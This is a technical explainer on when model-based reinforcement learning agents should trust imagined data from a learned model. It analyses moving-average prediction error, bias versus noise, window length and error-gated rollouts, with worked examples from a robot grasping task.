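# Using prediction error to decide when to trust a learned model in reinforcement learning

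## What is a learned model, and what does trusting it mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model, a function fitted to its experience that predicts what an action will lead to. It can then practise on predictions, which take only computing time, instead of on real trials that take hours or break equipment. But the agent learns the wrong behaviour when it practises on wrong predictions. One safeguard that takes little computation is to compare the model's recent predictions with what then happened, and to train on more of the model's simulated experience when the two agree. The errors this safeguard must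 catch depend on how agents use learned models and how those models fail.

### The basic terms

A robot hand has to pick up a glass from a table. The state describes the situation at one moment, here the joint angles and the positions of the fingers and the glass. An action is a command to the motors. The reward is a single number, say +1 when the glass leaves the table upright, −1 when it falls over and 0 at every other step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

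Each step produces a record of the state, action, reward and next state, called a real transition. Many agents store their real transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so they can learn from one attempt at the glass many times.

Since nearly all rewards in this task are zero, reward alone is a poor guide to whether a small movement to the left was a good idea. The value function fills the gap. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define the value of a state as the sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from there under a given policy, with later rewards discounted:

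$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A state in which the hand's fingers are open around the glass has a high value, even though reaching it earns no reward. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates action values from single transitions. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent computes a target,

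$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

where $b$ runs over the actions available in $s'$. It then corrects its old estimate by moving it part of the way towards the target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. The target contains the agent's current estimate for the next state, so if $s'$ is wrong, the update uses the wrong state's value to change the estimate for $s$.

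### Planning and Dyna

A learned model takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state and reward. Fitting it is ordinary supervised learning, in which an optimiser adjusts the parameters until the squared distance between predicted and recorded next states is small. An imagined transition is one whose reward and next state come from the model. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back into the model with a new action produces a rollout.

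The most direct use of a learned model is planning. The agent runs candidate sequences of actions through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and executes the first action of the best sequence. It then usually plans again from the state it has actually reached. The robot would compare many imagined reaches, move a little, look, and compare again.

The other main use goes back to Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes its best-known form, Dyna-Q. At each step the agent acts, makes a Q-learning update from the real transition, and stores the observed outcome in its model. Then, $K$ times, it picks a state and action from past experience, uses the model to predict the reward and next state, and applies the same Q-learning update to this imagined transition. Because the update is the same for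 real and imagined transitions, any check on the imagined ones has to come before the update or change it.

A learned model can make learning much faster. Rawat reports that in Sutton's original maze, an agent with 50 imagined updates per real step came close to the best performance in about three episodes, while an agent with none took about twenty-five. Rawat's own maze experiment, averaged over thirty runs, also shows what happens when the model becomes outdated. After 1,000 steps, an opening in a wall moved, with no signal to the agent. By then, the agent with 50 imagined updates had reached the goal 42.2 times on average, and plain Q-learning 2.9 times. In the next 2,000 steps, the first agent, whose model still described the old wall, reached the goal only 9.8 more times. It stayed ahead of plain Q-learning, which added 0.6, but had lost most of the benefit of its model.

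### Value expansion

Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more limited use. In value expansion the model supplies a short rollout that improves the target for a value estimate. In the form that Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, the $h$-step target for a real transition is

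$$\hat\rho_h = r_{t+1} + \left(\gamma\,\hat r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1}\,\hat r_{t+h}\right) + \gamma^{h} \max_{b} \hat Q(\hat s_{t+h}, b)$$

Hats mark estimates. The first reward is real. The next $h-1$ rewards come from a rollout that starts at the real next state, and the last term is the estimated value of the state where the rollout ends. With $h=1$ there is no rollout and the formula reduces to the Q-learning target. (Feinberg and colleagues count only the imagined steps, so their horizon $H$ equals $h-1$.) An agent can compute targets for several values of $h$ and average them, giving less weight to targets that rest on unreliable predictions.

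A flawed value estimate does less harm this way because it enters only at the end, after discounting. Feinberg and colleagues show that $H$ imagined steps multiply the estimate's mean squared error by about $\gamma^{2H}$, provided the model is nearly perfect and the value estimate is as good on imagined states as on real ones. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and five steps, that factor is roughly a third. They add that the value estimate is rarely as good on imagined states when the training states come from an exploring policy.

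How much the model's accuracy matters is open to dispute. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator, which removes model error. On five continuous control tasks, extending targets beyond about five imagined steps brought little further benefit in most cases, and agents using the simulator learned only marginally faster than agents using a learned model at the same horizon. They exempt Dyna-style training from this conclusion, because it treats imagined transitions exactly like real ones and so depends directly on the model's quality. Knowing where a model is wrong is therefore likely to help a Dyna agent more than an agent that only uses a reasonably good model for value expansion.

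### How small errors become large ones

Suppose the model places the fingers two millimetres too far left after the first imagined step. The second prediction starts from that wrong position and adds its own error. Ten steps later, the model predicts that the fingers close around the glass, when the same commands would have made the real fingers hit its rim. The accumulated error also takes the rollout into states unlike any in the replay buffer, where even a single prediction tends to be worse. Feinberg and colleagues found that the average error on a simulated running robot rose with the number of steps predicted. Practitioners often keep rollouts short for this reason.

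A second problem arises because the agent uses the model to choose actions. The model makes some outcomes look worse than they are and others better. Training makes actions with a high predicted return more likely, whether they are good or the model is too optimistic about them. The agent can't tell these cases apart using the model alone, so a more thorough search will turn up more overrated actions. For example, if the replay buffer holds no fast grabs from above, the model may extrapolate and predict that a fast grab ends with the glass in the hand. The policy then settles on fast grabs and drops the real glass.

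The name for this is model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning: the policy finds transitions that the model misestimates and collects high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express it as an inequality,

$$\eta(\pi) \geq \hat\eta(\pi) - C$$

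where $\eta(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in the environment, $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its expected return in the model, and $C$ a bound on the shortfall. Keeping $C$ small limits exploitation, and they point to two ways of doing so: use short horizons, or use the model only in regions where it is accurate.

Some agents do little to exploit errors in their model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planning agent on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright. The differences were small over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step, which leave little time for an error to do damage. That is plausible, but the comparison covered only one task and did not vary either factor.

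### Three sources of error

A prediction can be wrong for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) distinguish three such reasons in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*.

Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the environment itself. For example, neither a record of every past throw of a die nor a larger model helps predict the next throw. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a die still follows physical laws, so what counts as noise depends partly on what the observer can measure.

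Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the right settings of the model because data is limited. Someone who has driven to a new job only twice has a rough idea of the average trip time, and another month of driving will give them a good estimate. The robot's model has high parameter uncertainty in the far corner of the table, where the robot has rarely reached.

Model inadequacy is the error that remains even with unlimited data because the model cannot represent the environment. For example, a straight line fitted to a town's temperatures from January to December will predict winters that are too warm and summers that are too cool, even with a century of records. Similarly, a small neural network that can represent only smooth motion will miss the moment when a glass tips.

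A model's inadequacy is easy to overlook, but it can harm learning. Abbas and colleagues ran value expansion on Acrobot with model networks of 128, 64, 16 and 4 hidden units. Compared with the same agent without a model, the two larger models could speed up learning, while the two smaller ones severely damaged it.

Talvitie and colleagues built a corridor task called Go-Right to isolate the problem. The agent loses a point for each of the ten steps it takes to reach a place where it can win a prize, and two lamps light up when it has won. Whether it wins depends on a third light, whose pattern the model cannot predict because it depends on more than the current state. A model that looks only at the current state can do no better than predict a brightness of one third for each prize lamp, which never occurs in the environment. The agent's value table treats anything below one half as "off",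 so imagined visits in effect never win the prize. The agent never learned to walk right with five-step targets, and it still failed with two-step targets, which use just one imagined step, while plain Q-learning found a good policy. Nothing in the corridor is random, and the researchers wrote the models by hand as exact best fits, so neither noise nor lack of data can explain the failure. Short rollouts do not make up for an inadequate model, and pessimistic errors can do as much harm as optimistic ones.

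Such an error can also sustain itself. Rawat describes a result from economics in which an agent settles on the best-fitting wrong model and acts on it. From then on, the agent gathers only data that don't contradict the model, so more data of the same kind don't correct the error.

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these ideas, and "epistemic uncertainty" in particular has several meanings. Talvitie and colleagues use it for parameter uncertainty alone and treat model inadequacy separately. Frauenknecht and colleagues use it for uncertainty due to lack of data, and rely on it as a sign of model error because they assume the model has enough capacity. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) finds that some authors count inadequacy as epistemic and others do not. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a deeper split among definitions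 based on disagreement, on the number of models that could still explain the data, and on how well the training data support a prediction. A report of low epistemic uncertainty may therefore mean only that more data would not change the model, even if the model is badly wrong. "Parameter uncertainty" and "model inadequacy" are safer terms.

### Where the model is wrong, and what to do about it

Trusting a learned model means letting its predictions change the policy or the value estimates. Trust can be partial and can vary from place to place. For example, the robot might rely on its model when moving through empty air, but hardly at all within a centimetre of the glass. Abbas and colleagues split the task into two problems, finding out when the model is accurate and designing a planning method that uses that information.

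Evaluating the error signal separately from the agent's response to it helps explain failures. If a robot with an error signal still knocks over a glass, the signal may have missed the dangerous region, or it may have flagged the region correctly and the agent responded badly. The final reward looks the same in both cases. Abbas and colleagues therefore included an agent that received the true squared error of its model, which no real agent has, so that they could judge the planning method separately from the quality of the signal.

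Even a perfect error signal would not settle what the agent should do. Some errors do no harm. For example, a model may predict the reflections on the glass badly without any effect on the grasp. Gammelli and colleagues point out that fitting a model minimises prediction error, whereas the agent is after reward, and the two aims can diverge. Where an error does matter, the agent could refuse imagined transitions from the region where it occurs, cut its rollouts short before they get there, or give the resulting targets less weight. It could also send the hand into that region to collect more real attempts, which is the right response if the error comes from parameter uncertainty. If the error comes from noise or an inadequate model, the extra attempts may break many glasses and leave the predictions about as wrong as before.

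## What does the average prediction error measure?

Averaging a model's recent prediction errors takes almost no computation, because training already computes them. The meaning of the average depends on which predictions it includes and why they were wrong.

### The moving average

Hafez, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Intrinsically Motivated Robotic Grasping with Learning-Adaptive Imagination in Latent Space*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to grasp a glass using camera images. An encoder, a neural network that compresses each image into 16 numbers, supplies the state. The model predicts the next 16 numbers and the reward, and its error on one transition is

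$$e_i = \lVert \hat s_{i+1} - s_{i+1} \rVert^2 + (\hat r_{i+1} - r_{i+1})^2$$

The average prediction error is the mean over the $\sigma$ most recent predictions:

$$\bar e_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{\sigma} e_i$$

Hafez and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 40.

The relative size of the two squared errors depends on the units. Suppose the model misplaces the hand by 3 millimetres in one direction and 4 in another, and predicts a reward of 0 when the actual reward is −1. The squared distance is 25 in millimetres but 0.25 in centimetres, while the squared reward error is 1 either way. In the grasping task, a success earned 10 points. Predicting no reward for a successful grasp therefore added 100 to the sum, or 2.5 to the average, until 40 newer predictions had replaced that error.

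The reward in this formula also included a bonus for exploring, which the agent calculated partly from changes in the average itself. In a follow-up paper, *Improving robot dual-system motor learning with intrinsically motivated meta-control* (2020), Hafez, Weber and colleagues had the model predict only the reward from the environment.

An agent can keep one average error for the whole model or one for each region of the state space. Suppose 90% of the robot's recent steps were in empty air, with a mean error of 0.01, and 10% were near the glass, with a mean error of 1. The global average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, which is about eleven times the error in the air and a ninth of the error near the glass. It would also fall if the robot spent more of its steps in empty air, even if the model stayed the same.

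Hafez and colleagues keep a separate average, and a separate small model, for each region. The agent builds the regions as it explores by storing some encoded states as reference points. It assigns each new state to the nearest reference point, and adds a new one when a state lies too far from the existing ones. Regional averages take longer to collect enough predictions. A global average collects 40 predictions in 40 steps, but a region that the robot crosses twice per episode needs 20 episodes. A regional average also still covers many states and actions, so accurate predictions a centimetre away can keep the average low despite a large error at the rim of the glass.

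### Noise and bias in one number

Take one state and one action. Let $Y$ be one coordinate of the outcome, such as the position of the glass after a push, let $\mu$ be its true mean, and let $m$ be the model's prediction. The miss $Y - m$ equals $(Y - \mu) + (\mu - m)$. Squaring it and taking the expected value gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu-m)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-\mu] + (\mu-m)^2$$

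The middle term is zero because $Y$ equals $\mu$ on average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mu-m)^2$$

With several coordinates, the expected squared error is the sum of these expressions. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) use the same identity in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* to separate three quantities that researchers often confuse. The expected squared error measures how well the model predicts, the variance measures how much the outcomes scatter, and the squared distance, or squared bias, measures how far the prediction is from the true mean.

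The average prediction error can't separate noise from bias. Suppose part of the table is uneven, and a push there moves the glass 1 cm left or 1 cm right with equal probability. The model predicts no movement, which is the mean outcome and the best single prediction under squared error, but it is off by 1 cm every time. On the smooth part, the same push always moves the glass 1 cm right, but the model still predicts no movement, so it is again off by 1 cm every time.

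| Part of the table | Variance of outcome | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, model as good as possible | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth, model wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, every prediction has a squared error of 1 in both places, so a longer window would not help tell them apart. The signed errors would, because they average zero on the uneven part and 1 cm on the smooth part. But keeping the sign helps only if the model misses in the same direction throughout a region. If it predicts too far left for half the actions and too far right for the other half, the signed errors again average zero.

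The confusion matters when an agent decides where to collect more data, because more pushes could help only on the smooth part. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a "noisy-TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors seeks out sources of randomness. To avoid this, the agent needs a separate estimate of the noise to subtract from the error.

In the Go-Right corridor, whether an error is noise or model inadequacy depends on what the state contains. The model predicts a brightness of one third for a prize lamp that is either on or off. If the lamp comes on in one visit out of three, the expected squared error is $\tfrac13(\tfrac23)^2 + \tfrac23(\tfrac13)^2 = \tfrac29$. All of this error is variance given only the current state, but it is all model inadequacy given the full history, because the history determines the outcome.

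*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists training that fails to find the best parameters as a cause of bias, in addition to scarce data and an inadequate model. In *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) split the expected error into noise, squared bias and variance, which describes how much the model would change with different training data. A robot has only one training history, so this variance appears as part of the distance between $\mu$ and $m$.

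### Is the average unbiased?

Hafez and colleagues call the average "an unbiased estimate of how unreliable the recent local predictions are". An estimate is unbiased if its expected value equals the quantity it estimates, so the claim depends on what "how unreliable" means. If it means the mean of the last 40 errors, the average is that mean by definition, not an estimate of it.

A more useful reading concerns expected errors. Let $L_i$ be the expected error of the model as it stood at prediction $i$, given everything the agent had recorded by then. If the agent scores each prediction before it trains on the transition, then $e_i$ equals $L_i$ on average, and

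$$\mathbb{E}[\bar e_t] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{\sigma} \mathbb{E}[L_i]$$

The average is then an unbiased estimate of the mean expected error of the last $\sigma$ versions of the model, each evaluated on the kind of transition the agent was encountering at the time. Statisticians call this procedure test-then-train or prequential evaluation. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) analyses a version called rolling validation, which evaluates each successive model on one new, independent observation. A robot's successive states are not independent, but the equation above still holds as long as the model has not yet trained on the outcome it is predicting.

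The claim fails if the agent trains on a transition before recording its error. Training pulls the prediction $m$ towards the outcome $Y$, noise included, so the middle term in the derivation becomes negative and the recorded error is too low. If the agent takes ten training steps on a transition and each removes a tenth of the remaining difference between $m$ and $Y$, about 35% of the difference is left, and only 12% of the squared error. Hafez and colleagues took ten steps per transition, though the size of the effect in their model is unknown. Their pseudocode computes the error before the update, as the claim requires, but their description of the whole system mentions the update first.

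### Why the next error can differ

To decide whether to train on an imagined transition, an agent needs its current model's error on that transition. An average of past errors can be far from that error, even if the average is unbiased.

One reason is that the model keeps changing. In a full window from one region of the grasping task, the model that made the newest prediction has had 390 more training steps than the one that made the oldest. While the model is improving, the average is higher than its current error. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that test-then-train evaluation gives more pessimistic results than a separate test set, and recommends forgetting old errors to reduce the effect. *OEUVRE* (Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh, 2025) points out that the known error bounds for a test-then-train average apply to the loss averaged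 over time, not to the current model's loss.

Their remedy is to score each new observation twice, with the current model and with the previous one:

$$\hat L_t = e_t^{\text{new}} + (1-w)\left(\hat L_{t-1} - e_t^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the old estimate is 0.50, and an unusually hard transition has a prediction error of 0.70 under the previous model and 0.60 under the current one. With $w = 0.1$, the new estimate is 0.60 + 0.9 × (0.50 − 0.70) = 0.42. An ordinary weighted average would rise to 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.51, even though the model has improved. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased for the current model whatever the weights. The proof assumes that observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but a robot's transitions are not drawn this way.

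The policy also changes. Suppose that near the glass, 38 of the last 40 actions were slow approaches with an error of 0.05, and two were fast grabs with an error of 4. The average error is about 0.25. If the policy now chooses a fast grab half the time, the expected error is about 2.0, eight times as high, although the model is the same. The problem is worse if the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true dynamics, because where it is wrong then depends on the data it was trained on. A straight line fitted to slow movements is wrong in different places from one fitted to fast movements. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the related point that when a model is misspecified, how far new data can reduce uncertainty generally depends on the policy that collects the data, even if the data are unlimited.

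The agent could reweight old errors to match its new policy, but it has no errors for actions it never took. Abbas and colleagues observe that a finite dataset will not contain a transition for every state and action. In the grasping task, the robot explored by adding random variation to its preferred action, with a standard deviation of 0.35 radians, or about 20 degrees. Imagined actions came from the same current policy, so they stayed close to the actions the robot was taking at the time. They are less likely to stay close to the recorded actions when the policy changes quickly. Model exploitation can then go unnoticed, because the region's average error stays low until the robot tries one of the overrated grabs.

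Another problem arises when the agent learns its state encoding. Suppose the average consists of 0.8 from the next state and 0.4 from the reward, and the encoder halves all its outputs. The state part falls to a quarter, so the total drops from 1.2 to 0.6 even though the agent predicts the glass's position no better than before. Hafez and colleagues also train a decoder to reconstruct the image from the encoding, which discourages the encoder from dropping information. But the decoder can compensate for a change of scale, so it doesn't keep the error's units constant. The reference points that define the regions are also old encodings, so when the encoder changes, the same view of the table may fall into a different region and receive that region's average.

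### How long should the window be?

A short window gives a noisy average, because a few lucky or unlucky predictions can dominate it. A long window includes errors from old models and old policies. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, put a bound on the sum of the two effects. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, observations are independent, and the expected error changes by at most $\Delta$ from one observation to the next. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average of the last $k$ errors then differs from the current expected error by at most

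$$(k-1)\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The table below evaluates this expression for slow drift ($\Delta$ = 0.001) and fast drift ($\Delta$ = 0.01).

| Window $k$ | Noise | Staleness, slow drift | Total, slow drift | Staleness, fast drift | Total, fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
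| 63 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.99 | 2.06 |

The best window is about 63 predictions under slow drift and 14 under fast drift. Its length is proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$, so when drift is ten times faster, the best window is less than a quarter as long. These figures are for the worst case. If the expected error falls steadily by 0.01 per prediction, an average over 40 predictions is too high by about 0.2, which is half the staleness in the table.

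Hafez and colleagues chose their window of 40 through preliminary experiments. Each region has its own window, so the same length can suit one region and not another. A regional model trains only when the robot visits its region, but the encoder and the policy change at every step. In a region that the robot rarely enters, they change much more between one recorded error and the next, so the drift per prediction is faster. The best window is therefore shorter in such a region, but a window of 40 covers more time there than in any other.

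Abrupt changes cause a different kind of lag. If someone replaces the glass with a heavier one, the model's error might jump from 0 to 1. After ten more predictions, a window of 40 still holds 30 zeros, so the average is only 0.25.

An agent can also use the data to choose the window. Han and colleagues compare the average over each candidate window with the averages over all shorter ones. They treat any difference too large to be chance as a sign of staleness, and choose the window with the smallest estimated total of noise and staleness. The result is as accurate as the average over the window that minimises the bound, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, and the method doesn't require the drift to be known in advance. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets to filter noise out of the sequence, and reaches optimal error rates with no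 explicit window. Both methods take more computation than a plain average. A fading average takes less computation than either. It multiplies the old average by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new error, so the agent doesn't have to store old errors, but someone still has to choose the factor.

### Errors that doubt about parameters misses

Despite its limits, the average can reveal an inadequate model when measures of parameter uncertainty do not. Suppose we fit a straight line to $y = x^2$, with no noise and $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line is flat, at a height of one third. As data arrives, parameter uncertainty falls towards zero, and after a million observations any two fitted lines will nearly coincide. But a running average of the squared errors settles at 4/45, or about 0.09, however much data arrives.

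The same thing happens in neural networks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) that these methods leave out bias. They trained ten networks on a curve that was steep and almost noiseless on one side. The networks failed to follow the steep part but largely agreed with each other, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low and its estimate of noise was far too high. For safety-critical uses, the paper recommends checking bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge. A test-then-train average provides such a check with little computation, since every new transition is held-out data until the model trains on it.

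The gap may matter less for very large models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates the uncertainty that methods can detect by varying the weights of a fixed architecture from the uncertainty they miss. It concludes that ensembles capture a growing share of the total as language models get larger. The regional models in the grasping task are very small, with 20 hidden units each.

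The average prediction error reflects a model's mistakes only after the robot has made real transitions that reveal them. If the model is wrong about a corner of the table that the robot has never reached, no recorded error reflects that, and a newly created region starts with an empty window. Measures of parameter uncertainty can flag such places before the first visit, because models trained on the same transitions tend to make different predictions where they had little data.

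## How does the average error decide whether imagined data are used?

An agent needs a rule for turning an average error, such as 0.3, into a decision about whether to imagine a transition. Hafez and colleagues call their 2019 rule learning-adaptive imagination. It scales the current region's average error to a value between 0 and 1, then draws a random number to decide. The agent becomes less likely to imagine the transition as the error rises.

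### One pass through the algorithm

The agent runs the following procedure at every real time step.

1. The encoder compresses the current camera image.
2. The agent looks up the reference point nearest to the encoded state to identify the current region. The reference points are the nodes of a growing self-organising map.
3. The agent reads the region's average prediction error $\bar e_t$ and divides it by the largest value that this average has taken over a recent window. The result is the scaled error $\tilde e$.
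4. It draws a number $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1. If $c < 1 - \tilde e$, the policy chooses an action, the region's model predicts the next state and the reward, and the agent stores the imagined transition. Otherwise the rollout ends.
5. The agent finds the region of the predicted state and goes back to step 3, until the rollout reaches a maximum depth $D$.

Suppose the hand is above the glass, in a region with an average error of 0.3 and a recent maximum of 1.2. The scaled error is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, so the agent imagines a transition if $c$ is below 0.75. It draws 0.41 and imagines the transition. The predicted state is in a region nearer the glass, where the average error is 0.9 and the recent maximum is 1.0. The scaled error there is 0.9, so $c$ must be below 0.1 for the agent to continue. It draws 0.63, and the rollout ends after one imagined transition.

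The agent stores imagined transitions in a separate replay buffer because they contain encoded states rather than camera images. It trains on both buffers. The draw comes before the prediction, so a rejected transition takes almost no computation.

The probability of imagining falls linearly in the algorithm, by 0.1 for each rise of 0.1 in the scaled error, although a figure caption in the 2019 paper calls it "inversely proportional" to the error. Under an inversely proportional rule, doubling the error would halve the probability. If such a rule gave a probability of 1 at a scaled error of 0.1, it would give 0.5 at an error of 0.2, where the linear rule gives 0.8, and 0.1 at an error of 1, where the linear rule gives 0. The follow-up paper by Hafez and colleagues repeats the phrase once but elsewhere describes the probability as proportional to the model's accuracy, which is correct if accuracy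 means $1 - \tilde e$.

### How long do the rollouts get?

The agent draws a new number at every step, so a long rollout needs a whole series of lucky draws. If the scaled error is the same in every region the rollout passes through, the probability of completing at least $k$ steps is $(1-\tilde e)^k$. The expected number of steps is the sum of these probabilities up to the cap $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{steps}] = \sum_{k=1}^{D} (1-\tilde e)^k = \frac{(1-\tilde e)\left(1-(1-\tilde e)^D\right)}{\tilde e}$$

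| Scaled error | $D=1$ | $D=2$ | $D=7$ | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 4.70 | 9.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.19 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cap matters only where the scaled error is low. At 0.1, 48% of rollouts reach a cap of seven steps. At 0.5, fewer than 1% do. (The loop in the published pseudocode starts counting at zero and continues while the count is at most $D$, which allows one step more than the stated cap. With eight steps, the figure of 4.70 becomes 5.13 and the others in its column hardly change.)

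At a scaled error of 0.5, a new draw at each step gives rollouts an average length of 1.0 step. Most of the imagined transitions then start close to a real state, which suits a learned model whose errors accumulate. If a single draw decided the whole rollout, half of the rollouts would run for seven steps and half would never start, for an average of 3.5.

The gate also changes which situations the agent practises. Suppose half of all rollouts start in empty air, with a scaled error of 0.1, and half start near the glass, with a scaled error of 0.8, and each stays in its region. With a cap of seven, 95% of the imagined transitions then come from the air, compared with half if there were no gate. The agent therefore gets accurate imagined practice in the easy part of the task but has to learn the grasp itself mostly from real attempts.

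### Dividing by the recent maximum

The division in step 3 looks like a technical detail, but it determines what the gate responds to. The probability of admission can be written as

$$1 - \tilde e = \frac{\bar e_{\max} - \bar e_t}{\bar e_{\max}}$$

where $\bar e_{\max}$ is the region's recent maximum. This is the fraction by which the average error has fallen from its recent peak. A region whose average fell from 2.0 to 0.5 has a scaled error of 0.25, so the gate admits three quarters of its transitions. A region that has stayed at 0.02 has a scaled error of 1, and the gate refuses them all, although its model is 25 times more accurate by this measure.

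In practice, the average error always fluctuates. If it varies between 0.015 and 0.025, a typical value of 0.02 gives a scaled error of 0.8, and the gate admits 20% of the imagined data. The gate is open here only because of random variation, and it would open wider in a region where the errors vary more.

A single successful grasp, a rare event, adds 2.5 to a region's average if the model fails to predict it, as calculated earlier. If the average is otherwise 0.1, it jumps to 2.6, which is also the new maximum, and the gate stays almost shut for the next 40 predictions in that region. Then the grasp's error drops out of the average, and the scaled error falls to 0.1/2.6, or about 0.04. The gate now admits 96% of transitions until the peak leaves the window for the maximum, even though the model may have learned nothing about grasps.

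The gate's behavior therefore depends heavily on the length of this second window. If the window reaches back to the start of training, the peak is usually the error of the untrained model, and the gate opens as the model improves, as is presumably intended. With a short window, the scaled error measures recent improvement. For example, if a region's average halves within every window, the scaled error stays at 0.5, whether the average is falling from 2.0 to 1.0 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Once the model stops improving, the average levels off, the old peak leaves the window, and the gate closes on a region that may by then be the most accurate on the table.

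Using a ratio still has advantages. It has no units, so nobody has to decide in advance how large an error in an encoded state is acceptable. It also recovers when the encoder changes its scale. If the encoder halves its outputs, the squared errors fall to a quarter and the gate wrongly opens, but only until the old errors have left both windows. The gate also starts closed in a new region, because the first average there is also the maximum, so the scaled error is 1 until the model improves there.

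### Other ways to scale the error

Several other rules would turn the same averages into probabilities. The table applies four of them, and the 2019 rule, to three regions. The agent could divide each average by one maximum shared by all regions, here 2.0. It could divide by a fixed tolerance, here 1.0, and cap the result at 1. It could rank the regions and keep the two thirds with the lowest averages. Or it could admit a transition with probability $\exp(-\bar e/\tau)$, with $\tau = 0.5$ here.

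| Region | Average error now | Own recent maximum | Own maximum | Shared maximum | Fixed tolerance | Best two thirds | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty air, steady | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Near the glass, improving | 0.5 | 2.0 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 37% |
| Table edge, steady | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Only the 2019 rule, which divides by each region's own maximum, favors the region near the glass over the empty air. The other rules keep the regions in order of error but fail in different ways.

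A shared maximum depends on the worst region. If a fourth region reached an average error of 20, the gate would admit at least 95% of transitions in all three regions of the table, even though their models hadn't changed. A fixed tolerance avoids this problem and is the natural choice when errors have a physical meaning, such as millimetres at the fingertip. With a learned encoder, though, what a given error means changes as the encoder changes. If the encoder halved its outputs, the average error at the table edge would fall from 1.0 to 0.25, and the gate would permanently switch from admitting no transitions there to admitting 75% of them.

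The exponential rule is convenient for rollouts because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the probability of completing a rollout depends only on the sum of the average errors along it. With $\tau = 0.5$, ten steps with an error of 0.05 and one step with an error of 0.5 both have a 37% chance of completion. A linear rule with a tolerance of 1 would complete the ten steps 60% of the time and the single step 50% of the time. The exponential rule still needs a value for $\tau$, which has the same units as the error, and a drifting encoder causes the same problem for it.

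Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, make the case for ranking. Their agent generates a batch of imagined transitions, gives each one an uncertainty score based on the disagreement among several models, and keeps a fixed fraction $w$ with the lowest scores. A ranking does not need a score in the right units, only one that tends to rise with the true error. They derive a bound on how far the value of a policy in the gated rollouts can be from its value in the environment:

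$$|Q - \tilde Q| \leq \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\epsilon \sum_{t} \gamma^t w_t$$

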